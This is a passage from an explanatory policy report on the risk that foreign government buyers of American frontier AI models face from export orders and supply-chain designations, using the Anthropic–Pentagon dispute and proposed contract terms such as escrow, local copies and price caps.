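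Even that did not make Anthropic accept the terms, and the Pentagon couldn't easily do without its models. In June, officials and company executives said the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*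 (2026).

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk. A foreign ministry could make a stronger version of this argument because it has less control over Anthropic than the Pentagon does and no say over the American government. Anthropic could also invoke its constitutional rights in American courts, while a foreign benefits office that loses access because of an American order has much weaker legal grounds to challenge it.

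### Terms worth asking for

A buyer country can still write better contracts than the standard ones. Most of the useful terms protect it against the supplier, but an export order would override several of them.

| Term | Protection against the supplier | Effect of an American export order |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version for three years | No forced retesting | The supplier must switch the version off if the order covers it |
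| Six months' notice of retirement | Time to test rivals | None; the June order took effect in about 90 minutes |
| A cap on the cost per letter | Limits price rises, though not cuts in quality | The cap is useless while there is no service |
| Export of logs, prompts and search index in open formats | Cheaper exit | Still useful if the office already has copies |
| Weights in escrow in the United States | A copy if the supplier fails or breaks its promises | Sending the copy abroad may need a licence |
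| A copy that local staff run on national premises | The supplier can't change or withdraw it | The copy keeps running, but updates and support may stop |

A price cap needs careful wording because AI gets cheaper quickly. If the price of a given capability kept falling by 71 percent a year, work that costs the benefits office $2.4 million this year would cost about $200,000 two years from now. A cap at this year's price would give the office very little protection. The office would do better with a clause entitling it to the supplier's lowest public price for any model that passes the office's tests.

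Under an escrow arrangement, a third party keeps a copy of the weights and hands it over if agreed conditions are met. Companies have long used escrow for ordinary software, but no frontier developer is publicly known to have accepted it for its best model. If the copy were stolen, the developer could lose its main asset, so it would probably want a very high price or offer only an older model. The copy's location also matters, because an escrow agent in Virginia must obey American orders, while one in the buyer's capital could release the weights unless the supplier had encrypted them and kept the key in its own country.

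Running a closed model in a local data centre gives a buyer government little protection if an American company still operates it. The Atlantic Council points out that American export jurisdiction generally applies to the technology and the company wherever they are. Chavez considers a domestically controlled operator the strongest protection for sensitive work, although he is mainly concerned with American authorities' power to demand data. Customer-held encryption keys reduce what a provider can hand over but don't remove that power.

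Chavez also proposes that Washington itself offer clearer rules on suspension and practical exit rights. For example, an order could exempt existing public services for 90 days unless officials found an immediate danger. This would put little burden on Washington in ordinary cases and give the benefits office most of the 14 weeks it needs to test and approve a replacement. A later administration could ignore a policy statement, so a buyer would want the rule in a regulation or treaty.

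Compensation is harder to obtain. If an 18-day suspension forced the office to write its letters by hand, at $40 an hour for labour, the office would spend about $3 million, more than five times its annual token bill with short drafts. A supplier would be unlikely to insure a customer against the supplier's own government for that annual fee, and most contracts excuse a party that stops service because the law requires it. The office could instead ask to leave without penalty, recover any prepaid fees and get help moving to another model. Those terms are cheap for a supplier to grant, but they are of little use to an office that has no other model ready.
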